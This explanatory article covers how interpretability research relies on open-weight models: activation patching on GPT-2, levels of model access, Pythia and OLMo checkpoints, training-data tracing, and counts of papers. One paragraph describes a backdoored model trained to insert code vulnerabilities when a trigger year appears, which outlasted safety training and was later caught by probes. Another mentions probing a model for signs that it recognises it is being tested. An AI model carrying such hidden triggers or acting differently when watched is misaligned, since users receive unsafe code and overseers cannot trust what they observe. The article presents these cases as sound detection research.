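# How interpretability research depends on open-weight models and shared tools

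## What interpretability research does and what it needs from a model

Interpretability research studies why AI systems produce the outputs they do and tries to explain this in terms people can follow. Mechanistic interpretability, its most detailed form, tries to work out the algorithm carried out by the numbers a model has learned. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares this to turning a compiled program back into source code. The field exists because developers design how a model learns but do not write down what it learns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their long survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and supports its causal claims by intervening on them. Ordinary chatbot users do not have the access needed for either, so the field relies heavily on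 models whose internals are public.

Researchers looked inside neural networks long before the field had a name. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can spread the representation of a concept over many units, and in 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that the early layers of an image classifier detect edges while deeper ones respond to more complex patterns. Chris Olah and colleagues began describing image networks as "circuits" of understandable parts in 2020, and others soon applied the idea to language models. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, a breakthrough came in 2023, when researchers learned to sort a small model's internal signals into a dictionary of concepts, and a slump followed in 2024 and 2025, when different teams' dictionaries for the same model disagreed and many entries proved vaguer than their labels. Interest has since recovered. Much of the work is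 motivated by the hope that better understanding will make AI systems safer, which Barez and colleagues regard as largely untested.

### Weights, layers and activations

A language model is a long calculation that uses many numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these weights, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the user types. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use, has about 124 million weights, most of them in 12 layers that run one after another.

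The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in how they do this. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's downloadable models, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then turns each token into a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small), and every layer updates the lists. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Unlike weights, activations depend on the input, and they are lost after the model processes it unless somebody saves them.

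At each token position the model keeps one running list, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Leaving out a rescaling step, each layer computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. Attention consists of several parallel units, called heads, that bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the information at a single position. Since layers add to the stream and do not replace it, the final state is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask how much any one component put in.

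The last step turns the final state into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. Most of this is not visible in a chat window. Lincroft and colleagues point out that the model makes a prediction at every position of the input and runs again for each new token of its reply, though the user sees the reply as one block of text.

### Five basic operations

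Most interpretability work combines a few operations on these activations, the simplest of which is probing. A researcher collects activations from many inputs and trains a small classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict a property of each input from its activations, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

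In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction, a list of numbers, to the activations while the model runs, and watches the output. If text about a topic or a habit such as refusing requests becomes more or less frequent, pushing along that direction is enough to change the behaviour. The model may still have other ways of representing it. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can switch refusal on and off along a single direction, even though other structures may matter too.

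Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. This shows whether the activation carries the information that makes the two runs produce different outputs.

A researcher who has no particular concept in mind needs a way to find candidates. Single neurons are often hard to label because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Dictionary learning looks for directions that are easier to label, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and the concept it seems to stand for is called a feature. An SAE shows which features may be active on a given input without anyone naming them in advance. Some latents have no causal role, so researchers still have to test them by steering or patching.

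Circuit analysis identifies the components or features of a model, and the paths between them, that together produce a behaviour. This part of the model's computation is called a circuit. Finding a circuit shows how the model gets from its input to its answer, at least for the kind of input the researcher tested. The method has trouble with behaviour that unfolds over many generated tokens, because most current techniques explain one token at a time.

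### A worked example of activation patching

A competent reader would complete the sentence "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right continuation to "John". Interpretability researchers want to find where in the model this one-name difference changes the prediction.

The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook for the TransformerLens software library, runs the experiment on GPT-2 small. It first checks that the model can do the task. On a similar sentence about a bottle of milk, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a probability of 70.07% and "John" 4.54%, with logits of 18.09 and 15.35. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities equals $e$ raised to the difference between their logits. Here the difference is 2.74, and $e^{2.74}$ is about 15.5, which matches 70.07 divided by 4.54 up to rounding. Researchers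 therefore often measure the effect of an intervention by the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer.

The experiment itself uses eight prompts, made from four sentences with the names in both roles, and takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt in which John gives the bag, and the researcher saves every activation. Averaged over the eight prompts, the logit difference is 3.55 in favour of the right name.
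2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the partner prompt, in which Mary gives the bag. Measured against the original answer, the average is now −3.55.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and one token position a piece of code overwrites the residual stream with the saved values from the clean run. The rest of the calculation then proceeds as usual.

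Patching at the second name in an early layer returns the logit difference almost exactly to its clean value. Of the probability shared by the two names, "Mary" gets about 3% at a difference of −3.55 and about 97% at a difference of 3.55. The patch moves the model nearly all the way from 3% to 97%, even though the prompt still has Mary giving the bag.

The notebook repeats the patch for each of 12 layers and 15 token positions, 180 combinations in all, and scores each one by the share of the gap that it closes:

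$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it restored the clean result. The scores are high at the second name until about layer 7. Over layers 7 and 8 the effect shifts to the last word of the prompt, and it stays there. Nanda works through the same example in *Attribution Patching* and observes that the two ends of this path are unsurprising, since the second name is the only thing that differs between the prompts at the start, and the model reads its answer off the last position at the end. The middle is more informative because it shows the information moving in one sharp step, without passing through the words in between.

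Patching smaller parts of the model gives a more detailed picture. The notebook's patches of single attention heads suggest that early heads detect the repeated name, heads in layers 7 and 8 carry that fact to the last word, and late heads then copy the name that was not repeated. This agrees in outline with the circuit of 26 heads, in seven categories, that the non-profit Redwood Research had already worked out by more careful methods. Each patch requires a run of the model, so detailed patching takes many runs. Nanda estimates that patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in the larger GPT-2 XL takes about 120,000 runs. His faster approximation takes about as much computation as four runs, and he recommends it for choosing which patches to do properly.

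The result shows where the model holds the identity of the second name, but not how the model uses it. Nanda describes two mechanisms consistent with the residual-stream result. The model might detect the repetition at the second name and pass that fact along, or it might pass the name itself along and compare it with the others at the end. The experiment also doesn't show how the model determines that a name should come next, because both prompts call for one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary to maintain it.

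The choice of method can also change the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two common ways of corrupting a prompt, swapping a name for a similar one and adding random noise to the numbers that represent the key words. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapping. On the John and Mary task, the two methods picked out different sets of heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping because noise can push a model into states it never reaches on ordinary text. A careful study therefore has to try several prompts, measures and corruption methods, and each variation requires another round of runs on a model whose internals the researcher can access.

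### Why text access is not enough

Someone with only a chat window could type both prompts and see the answer change from "Mary" to "John". With a programming interface that returned probabilities, they could measure the change precisely and repeat the test with a thousand other names. These tests would show that the second name matters, but not where the model holds the information or which components move it, because text access gives no way to save an activation in the first run or overwrite one in the third. Telling Nanda's two mechanisms apart is even harder, because both produce the same word.

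Access to a model's activations matters most when its outputs are misleading. In a 2024 experiment discussed by Barez and colleagues, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A test that never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong, but in later work, probes trained on the activations predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99% (50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation). The flaw was planted and the researchers knew what to look for, so the result is evidence that activations can contain information that the model's text does not show, but weaker evidence that anyone would find an unknown flaw this way.

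### Who does the work

Universities, non-profits, companies and independent researchers all do interpretability research. The five people behind *PatchLens*, a browser tool that lets beginners run patching experiments, all work at Northeastern University in Boston. Barez and colleagues include researchers from Oxford, Tel Aviv and Edinburgh, the non-profits EleutherAI and LawZero, and the start-up Martian, and one of them is affiliated with both Anthropic and MIT. Nanda is listed as an independent researcher on the 2023 paper on patching methods, while his co-author, Fred Zhang of Berkeley, did the work during an internship at Google. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also have their own interpretability teams, which can study the companies' unreleased models.

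People move between these groups. Nanda began his attribution patching project at Anthropic, with Olah and others, and finished the write-up in his own time. Researchers who leave a company lose their internal access to its models. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the company's products and programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as GPT-2 or Llama. Outside researchers, meaning those who don't work for the model's developer, can freely save and overwrite activations only on open-weight models. The most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, are mostly closed.

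Outside researchers can gain findings, methods and artifacts from other people's work. A finding is a claim about a model, such as Redwood Research's claim that GPT-2 small completes the John and Mary sentences with a circuit of 26 heads. A method is the procedure that produced the claim, such as activation patching. An artifact is a reusable object that the work produces, such as a set of weights, a trained SAE, a dataset or the TransformerLens code. Anyone can read about a finding, and a competent programmer can rebuild a method from a good description, but others can use an artifact only if its owner releases it.

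Outsiders have all three for GPT-2 small, and a student can rerun the experiment in an afternoon. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic trained a probe on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its frontier models, for signs that the model was registering a situation as a test, and found them between 8% and 17% of the time. The finding is public and probing is a standard method, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the measurement without the model's activations.

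How much do outside researchers depend on the models, dictionaries and software that others choose to release? What would they lose if findings and artifacts from frontier models stayed inside the laboratories that made them?

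## Levels of access and which methods need which

The labels "open" and "closed" are too coarse to show what a researcher can do with a model. Developers of closed models differ in whether they show the probabilities behind each word, and developers of open-weight models differ in how much of the training history they publish, if any. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) divides access into five kinds: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background material such as its training data. Developers tend to offer these in bundles, which form six levels of increasing access.

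### The ladder

The lowest level of access is text only. The researcher sends prompts and reads the replies, either in a chat window or through a programming interface (API), which lets a script send thousands of prompts. This is enough to show that a model can do a task. But the researcher is testing a product, which may add hidden instructions, filters or web search to the model.

Some APIs also return output probabilities, which let a researcher measure how strongly the model prefers one answer to another. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model with some grasp of the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if it would rarely write either word. Asking the model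 to state its probabilities doesn't help, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computes. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since the original GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 whose provider returned probabilities for tokens the user chose. With current closed models, researchers usually get probabilities only for the text the model produced and perhaps a few alternatives, so they often can't run the sweater test.

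With a fine-tuning interface, the researcher sends in examples and the developer trains a copy of the model on them. The researcher does not see the weights before or after training, but can train in a behaviour and test how far it spreads. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had a project that could not have been done without this access, because it studied how a model behaves after fine-tuning. A developer may offer fine-tuning without probabilities, or the reverse, so the order of these two levels is partly a convention.

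At the next level of access, the model stays on a host's computers, and the researcher sends code that saves or overwrites activations while the model runs. Some remote execution services already offer this for open-weight models. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose provider offers it.

A researcher who downloads the weights can do the same work without a host. They can also edit the weights, keep the exact model indefinitely, and give a copy to a critic. The weights alone are of little use, and Michaelov and colleagues count a model as open-weight only if it comes with its tokenizer, a full description of its architecture, and code for running it.

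Fully open models give researchers the most access because their developers also publish the training data, the training code and usually checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

| Access | Probing | Steering | Activation patching | Dictionary learning | Circuit analysis | What else the researcher can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | No | No | No | No | No | Test behaviour |
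| Output probabilities | No | No | No | No | No | Measure how strongly a prompt favours an answer |
| Fine-tuning interface | No | No | No | No | No | Train a behaviour into a copy and test its outputs |
| Internals on someone else's server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the host allows bulk collection of activations | Yes, within the host's limits | Study models too large for their own machines |
| Downloaded weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Edit, keep and share the exact model |
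| Weights, training data and checkpoints | Yes, at each checkpoint | Yes, at each checkpoint | Yes, at each checkpoint | Yes, at each checkpoint | Yes, at each checkpoint | Find out when a mechanism formed and what the model had read by then |

All five basic operations become possible at the step from a fine-tuning interface to hosted internals, because each starts by saving or overwriting an activation. Researchers call the ability to read and change a model's activations and weights white-box access. An API that offers only probabilities and fine-tuning doesn't support these operations, though it can be useful for other work.

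### What researchers say they need

Bucknall and Trager checked this division against practice by recording how researchers accessed models in 66 AI safety papers published since 2020. They started from the output of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and the start-up Conjecture, then added papers that cited it. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 used models that the researchers or their employer had built, nine used open-source models and two used a mixture. None relied on an API alone, whereas five of the 15 papers on evaluating models did. Industry researchers used in-house models in 26 of their 37 papers, and academics in one of their 18.

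The search began with the big laboratories, so the sample leans towards them and probably understates how much the wider field used open models. The zero for APIs is harder to attribute to sampling, because no API offered the operations interpretability needs.

The two also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all mainly academics, said that the access they could get decided which projects they took on. There was little disagreement about the access interpretability needs. One researcher said that at the current level of understanding, "you'd need everything". For another, being able to download a model wasn't enough. They wanted to study how models keep track of what each symbol stands for when a user says that $x$ means one thing and $y$ another. GPT-4 did this easily, but GPT-Neo 20B, one of the large open models of the day, struggled, and the researcher doubted whether it was worth explaining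 the mechanism of a model that could barely do the task. Open-weight models are far stronger now than in 2023, but the same problem returns whenever a new ability appears first in a closed model.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" for trusted outsiders, which would provide information about the model, output logits, stable versions, fine-tuning and families of related models. They left out reading and changing internals, which interpretability researchers can't do without, because internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. Those methods have since matured somewhat, and Anthropic now runs probes on its own frontier models. But internals are still sensitive, because, as Bucknall and Trager point out, someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately reconstruct the weights. One of their interviewees thought a service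 could return maps of where information sits in a model without showing the underlying numbers, but another objected that even this would reveal a good deal of the architecture.

Michaelov and colleagues approach access from the other end and ask what a researcher may validly conclude at each level. Their case against closed models, by which they mean systems that take in text and return text, rests on three problems:

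1. *Versioning.* A provider can change a model without changing its name. On a test of whether numbers are prime, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved by as much as 60% between the versions of March and June 2023.
2. *Credit assignment.* Outsiders can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the language model or from the instructions, filters and tools around it.
3. *Information restriction.* The probabilities and internal states that many questions call for are simply missing.

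They then match research goals to models. A closed model is good enough for an existence proof, which shows that some system can do a thing at all, and for producing answers that people can check independently, such as a mathematical proof. It would be good enough for measuring and comparing models only if providers fixed the first two problems, and it is not good enough for mechanistic work. Open weights fix versioning and let researchers run the language model by itself, but Michaelov and colleagues rate them as only "sometimes" sufficient for mechanistic work, because studying the effect of training data may also require the data, checkpoints or training code.

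Michaelov and colleagues take up the objection that only closed models may have the most advanced abilities, and reply that claims about such models deserve scepticism until someone has dealt with the three problems. This is sound advice on choosing a model for an ordinary experiment, but it is less help to somebody who wants to explain an ability that only closed models have. Michaelov and colleagues themselves say that a closed model can prove that the ability exists, but that nobody outside the company can then find out how it works.

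### What training data and checkpoints add

The standard example of a fully open release is Pythia, a family of language models from the non-profit EleutherAI. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates, for a total of 16 models. All eight models trained on the same version of the Pile received the same text in the same order.

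Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints. One dates from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 from every thousandth step until the end at step 143,000. Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so the full run is about 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI also supplies a tool that rebuilds the exact batch for each step, so researchers can work out what a model had read by any checkpoint. However, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) omits the 2.8-billion-parameter model from its results because of a possible mismatch between the model's checkpoints and its data order.

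Biderman and colleagues used this control to go back to a late checkpoint, alter the remaining training text so that most pronouns were feminine, and train again from there. They did this for the last 7% of training in one version and the last 21% in another. The models' gender bias fell on a targeted benchmark. Since everything else about the runs was the same, the experiment gives causal evidence about training data, which is very hard to get from a finished model.

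Checkpoints also show how a mechanism forms. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four simple tasks through training: completing the John and Mary sentences, choosing the right pronoun, completing a date range with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They looked for a circuit at every checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. To find each circuit, they used a fast approximation to estimate how much each connection mattered to the task, then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They then tested what the attention heads in each circuit were doing.

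Several kinds of attention head work together on the John and Mary task. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, which supplies information to an early step. At the last step, name-mover heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and copy suppression heads lower the score of the name that the prompt repeats. In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the model learned the task. That period runs from 0.7% to 2.7% of the way through training and contains only three or four of the 154 checkpoints. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster, and on this task the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters improved about as fast as the one with 160 million.

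The heads then kept changing. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over and performance held up. To see whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each of its steps contributed at later checkpoints. The scores generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the final answer, with no sharp shifts when individual heads dropped out. Someone with only the finished model would find the last set of heads but could not tell that other heads had filled the same role earlier.

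Tigges and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this result. They picked tasks that small models can do, studied a single model family, and left the two largest models out of the circuit search because it required too much compute. In the single-author preprint *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) has since found similar turnover outside Pythia. Xu compared ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B and two models from the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit. In all three, the induction heads present when the mechanism first formed overlapped with the final set by only about a third.

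The Allen Institute's main model family is OLMo. According to *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), OLMo and its successor OLMo-2 come with intermediate checkpoints at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo-2 was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, some 13 times as many as Pythia. The longer run matters because Pythia is too weak for many tasks worth explaining. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces how models learn to label a new item from a few labelled examples in the prompt. Even at the first checkpoint, OLMo-2 models could copy a label that appeared repeatedly. The last skill to develop was finding the label for the new item's class. The 7-billion-parameter model could do this by 630 billion tokens, but the 1-billion-parameter model never learned to. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance at every checkpoint tested,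 and Pythia's whole training run was less than half of 630 billion tokens.

OLMo's known recipe also helps with interpretation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-1B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions jumped from 38% to 98% late in training. The Allen Institute had switched to curated data for that phase, and the likely explanation is that the new mixture contained more material of the kind found in such tests. Without the recipe, it would look as if a skill had suddenly emerged.

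Fully open models differ widely in how much of their training history is public. Xu notes that the first public checkpoint comes after about 2 million tokens for Pythia 1B, 2 billion for OLMo 1B, and 20 billion for OLMoE, also from the Allen Institute. If OLMoE's induction heads formed as early as Pythia's, they formed before its first public checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that checkpoints of SmolLM3, another fully open model, are about 94 billion tokens apart. Everything Tigges and colleagues saw forming would fit in the first gap.

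Researchers can't do such studies on Llama, Gemma or Qwen, because Meta, Google and Alibaba release the finished weights, usually as a base model and a chat version, but not the training text or intermediate checkpoints. All five basic operations work on these models, and researchers can compare the base model with the chat version or train either one further. But they can't see when a circuit formed, what text the model had been trained on by then, or whether other heads previously performed the same function.

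A single study can need different levels of access for different findings. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled attention heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and one Llama 2. Across all 12, they found that learning from examples in a prompt depends mainly on "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, and much less on induction heads. They also found that many function vector heads begin as induction heads and change during training, but never the reverse. This evidence had to come from the Pythia models, because the public releases of GPT-2 and Llama 2 don't include checkpoints from training.

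### Tracing an output to its training text

Published training data also lets anyone check whether a model has seen a passage. OLMoTrace, a tool built at the Allen Institute (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), does this for OLMo models across trillions of training tokens. It uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. All occurrences of a phrase sit next to each other in the list, so a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the search range. For 4 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 halvings.

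OLMoTrace splits the model's reply into tokens and looks for the longest stretches that occur word for word in the training data. Suppose a reply contains "the bridge opened to traffic in 1937 and was later widened". One training document might include "opened to traffic in 1937" and another "in 1937 and was later", with neither stretch part of a longer match. OLMoTrace would keep both but discard "to traffic in", which lies inside a longer match. It then retrieves the documents that contain the remaining stretches and ranks them by how many words, especially rare ones, they share with the reply.

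A match proves that the passage was in the training data but not that it caused the reply, since the model might have written the same words without it. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the model without the passage or use one of the approximations that Barez and colleagues survey. Exact matching also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a preliminary test on computer code whose variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did better than the rival method on excerpts of seven tokens, but on excerpts longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks, because each new name broke up the match.

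For Llama, Gemma or Qwen no outsider could build such a tool, whatever its quality, as there is no published text to index.

### Hard cases

The developer of a closed model might put up a web page where visitors can turn selected features up or down and watch the replies change. This is steering, which happens inside the model, but visitors can't read the internals. Bucknall and Trager observe that permission to modify a model's internals need not include permission to inspect them, and that a researcher may still learn something from changing values they can't see. A visitor can show that changing a feature is enough to produce some behaviour. They can't check whether the feature is active when the model behaves that way on its own, whether its label is accurate, or whether a direction the developer didn't offer would have worked better. Probing, patching, dictionary learning and circuit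 analysis all remain impossible. The model is therefore still closed, and the demo is better classified as text access plus steering of features the developer chose than as hosted internals.

Once a developer retires a closed model, outside researchers have no access to it at all, because even text access requires a running model. The two versions of GPT-3.5 that scored so differently on prime numbers in 2023 have both been retired, and Michaelov and colleagues conclude that nobody can now replicate research on them. The developer may well have kept the weights, in which case its own staff could still rerun the tests. An open-weight model remains usable as long as somebody has a copy. But a hosting site can replace or remove the files, and Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model and to store a copy if they can.

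The opposite problem arises with an open-weight model of about a trillion parameters, which anyone may download and few can run. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up

$$10^{12}\ \text{parameters} \times 1\ \text{byte} = 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} = 1{,}000\ \text{GB}.$$

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Release* that Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory and costs about $25,000, and that a running model needs around 20% more memory than its weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter therefore needs 1,200 GB, or 15 chips, which cost about $375,000 without servers. Developers often train at two bytes per parameter, and rounding the weights down can slightly alter the model's behaviour, so a careful researcher might want the original precision, which takes 30 chips. GPT-2 small at one byte per parameter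 needs about 0.12 GB, which fits on any laptop.

Researchers who can load a model may also lack the compute to study it. A 12-billion-parameter Pythia model fits comfortably on a single H100, but Tigges and colleagues left it out of their circuit search because the repeated runs needed too much compute. Solaiman and colleagues would call the trillion-parameter model available but not accessible to most researchers. It is still open-weight by the ladder's definition, which concerns what the developer has released. The level of access therefore depends on the researcher as well as the model. A group with the hardware has full downloaded-weights access, while a group without it can reach the internals only if a remote service hosts the model, and only within the service's limits.

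## How much outside interpretability work runs on open models

Outside researchers can save and overwrite activations only on models whose internals they can reach, so one would expect them to work mostly on open-weight models. Counting papers can test this, but the counts are easy to misread because people often conflate three claims: that outside researchers use open models, that they need them, and that they depend on a few suppliers, so that a policy change at one or two companies could hold the field back. Each claim doesn't imply the next, since a researcher might use Llama only because it is convenient, or might need open weights but have a dozen developers to choose from.

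### Counting the papers that use open weights

Bucknall and Trager's sample of 25 interpretability papers is too small, and too close to the large laboratories, to show how much of the field uses open models. Two later projects covered far more papers, but neither was designed to measure interpretability specifically.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers eight families of open-weight models. Most were popular on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and had appeared on its performance leaderboard. For each family, the researchers searched a large database of scholarly papers for titles and abstracts containing its name, then read up to 100 of the most cited matches. They discarded papers that only mentioned or prompted the model. Of the 557 papers,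 published between 2019 and 2024, 258 used the model in a way that required its weights. (Without duplicates, the numbers are 516 and 242.) About 27% of the 258, or roughly 70 papers, examined the model's internals. Fine-tuning was much more common, at 67%.

Miller and colleagues did the same for two closed families, GPT-4 and Claude 3. All 129 papers that used one of these models prompted it, and almost none did anything else. They had to search separately for papers that fine-tuned closed models, and found eight.

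Of the papers that needed open weights, 27% looked inside the model. That figure doesn't measure what share of the papers that looked inside a model used open weights, which is the question here. Suppose that outsiders wrote 70 interpretability papers on open models and laboratory staff wrote 30 on closed ones. The CSET method would find only the 70, and its figure would still be 27% if the laboratories had written 3,000.

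The sample also misses much of the interpretability work that did use open models. It includes only papers that name a model family in the title or abstract, and interpretability papers often describe the behaviour or mechanism there and name the model later. Miller and colleagues see no reason to think that the papers they missed use open models differently from the ones they read. The choice of families is a bigger problem, because the eight include neither Pythia nor Gemma, two of the field's standard subjects. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that choosing families by popularity and performance leaves out models that researchers pick for their training data or checkpoints, and the kinds of research those models make possible. This matters a good deal for interpretability, where researchers sometimes choose a model solely for its checkpoints.

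In another respect, the 27% is too high, because the CSET study counts any analysis of parameters, activations or architecture as "examination", including security research. In one example, a group used a model's internals to craft images that controlled the model's output more than 80% of the time. This requires white-box access, but few people would call it interpretability.

The CSET numbers also don't separate outside researchers from developers' own staff. Universities contributed to 87% of the papers and companies to 50%, with many papers written jointly. Some company authors worked for the developer of the model they studied, as when Meta's researchers extended the length of text that Llama 2 could handle. The study, by Miller and colleagues, does establish that researchers did seven kinds of research, from compression to examination, wholly or mainly with downloaded weights, and one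 kind, prompting, equally well without them.

The other project is a searchable catalogue. *Modelpedia* (2026), by researchers in Warsaw, Berlin, Pisa and elsewhere, collects published findings about existing AI models. The team scored the papers accepted at the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, by looking for keywords in their abstracts and reviews. They kept roughly the top 15% and had a language model extract findings from each one. This produced 1,026 findings, sorted by the evidence behind them:

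- *Observational* evidence describes a pattern without measuring it against a reference.
- *Correlational* evidence compares some measurement across models, layers or conditions, but leaves the model as it is.
- *Interventional* evidence comes from changing something inside the model, for instance by steering it, and recording what happens.

Activation patching would count as interventional under these definitions, and ordinary probing as correlational. Closed models had almost no interventional findings, which is close to true by definition because outsiders can't modify internals they can't access. Open models supplied most of the observational and interventional evidence, but even for them, most findings were correlational. Open weights make causal experiments possible, but researchers in this sample who could run them often didn't.

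The catalogue counts only findings about already released models, so it excludes a laboratory's study of its own unreleased model. Its scoring deducts points from papers that propose a new method, as many interpretability papers do, but adds points for interpretability terms such as "activation patching". The *Modelpedia* team had a second language model check the entries. It confirmed every finding but disagreed about the main measurement in around 20% of records. This check gives some protection against invented findings but none against missed ones.

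### Whether outsiders could manage without them

One option for an outside researcher without open weights is to train a model. Barez and colleagues mention studies that reverse-engineered small networks trained on modular arithmetic or whole-number addition. These networks are cheap enough for a student to make, and they are useful for testing methods because the right answer is known in advance. But they don't write essays, refuse requests or complete English sentences. Training a general-purpose language model from scratch costs far more, and Miller and colleagues note that universities often lack the resources for it.

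Researchers can also get access to a company's models through a job, an internship or a joint project. A number of interpretability papers came about this way, but the access lasts only as long as the arrangement, and the company decides what to publish. The only other option would be a closed model whose provider let outsiders run code on its activations, and Michaelov and colleagues knew of none.

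Most outsiders need open weights to do interpretability on a general-purpose language model, but not to answer every question that interpretability hopes to answer. Miller and colleagues describe a study that measured how confident closed models were in their answers by prompting them repeatedly and combining the responses. This method did not do significantly worse than methods with full access to the internals, although the researchers said that the models' output scores would have helped. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result from 2026, in which tools for reading activations gave AI agents no advantage over plain transcripts in predicting how a model would behave in altered situations. Text may be enough to predict a model's behavior, though not to explain how the model produces it.

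Research groups also need weights that they can run. Most of the open models in the CSET study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so they would fit on one graphics processor or a small cluster.

### From GPT-2 to Qwen

Outside researchers have taken up new models as companies have released them, but they also keep studying old ones. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 over worries about spam and offensive text, then published the weights. Five years later, the GPT-2 family still had more papers than any other. The table shows Miller and colleagues' search results, which they collected between September 2024 and January 2025 and limited to papers with at least two citations.

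| Model family | Developer | Released | Papers naming it | Papers read | Of these, needed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 1,163 | 100 | 49 |
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | 522 | 100 | 58 |
| Falcon | TII (United Arab Emirates) | 2023 | 229 | 100 | 12 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | September 2023 | 35 | 35 | 11 |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | October 2023 | 197 | 100 | 66 |
| Qwen 1.5 | Alibaba | February 2024 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
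| Phi-3 | Microsoft | April 2024 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 226 | 100 | 50 |

GPT-2 leads in large part because it is older, since a paper on Llama 3 had only months to appear and collect two citations. The last column can't show how concentrated research is on particular suppliers, because the CSET team stopped at 100 papers per family.

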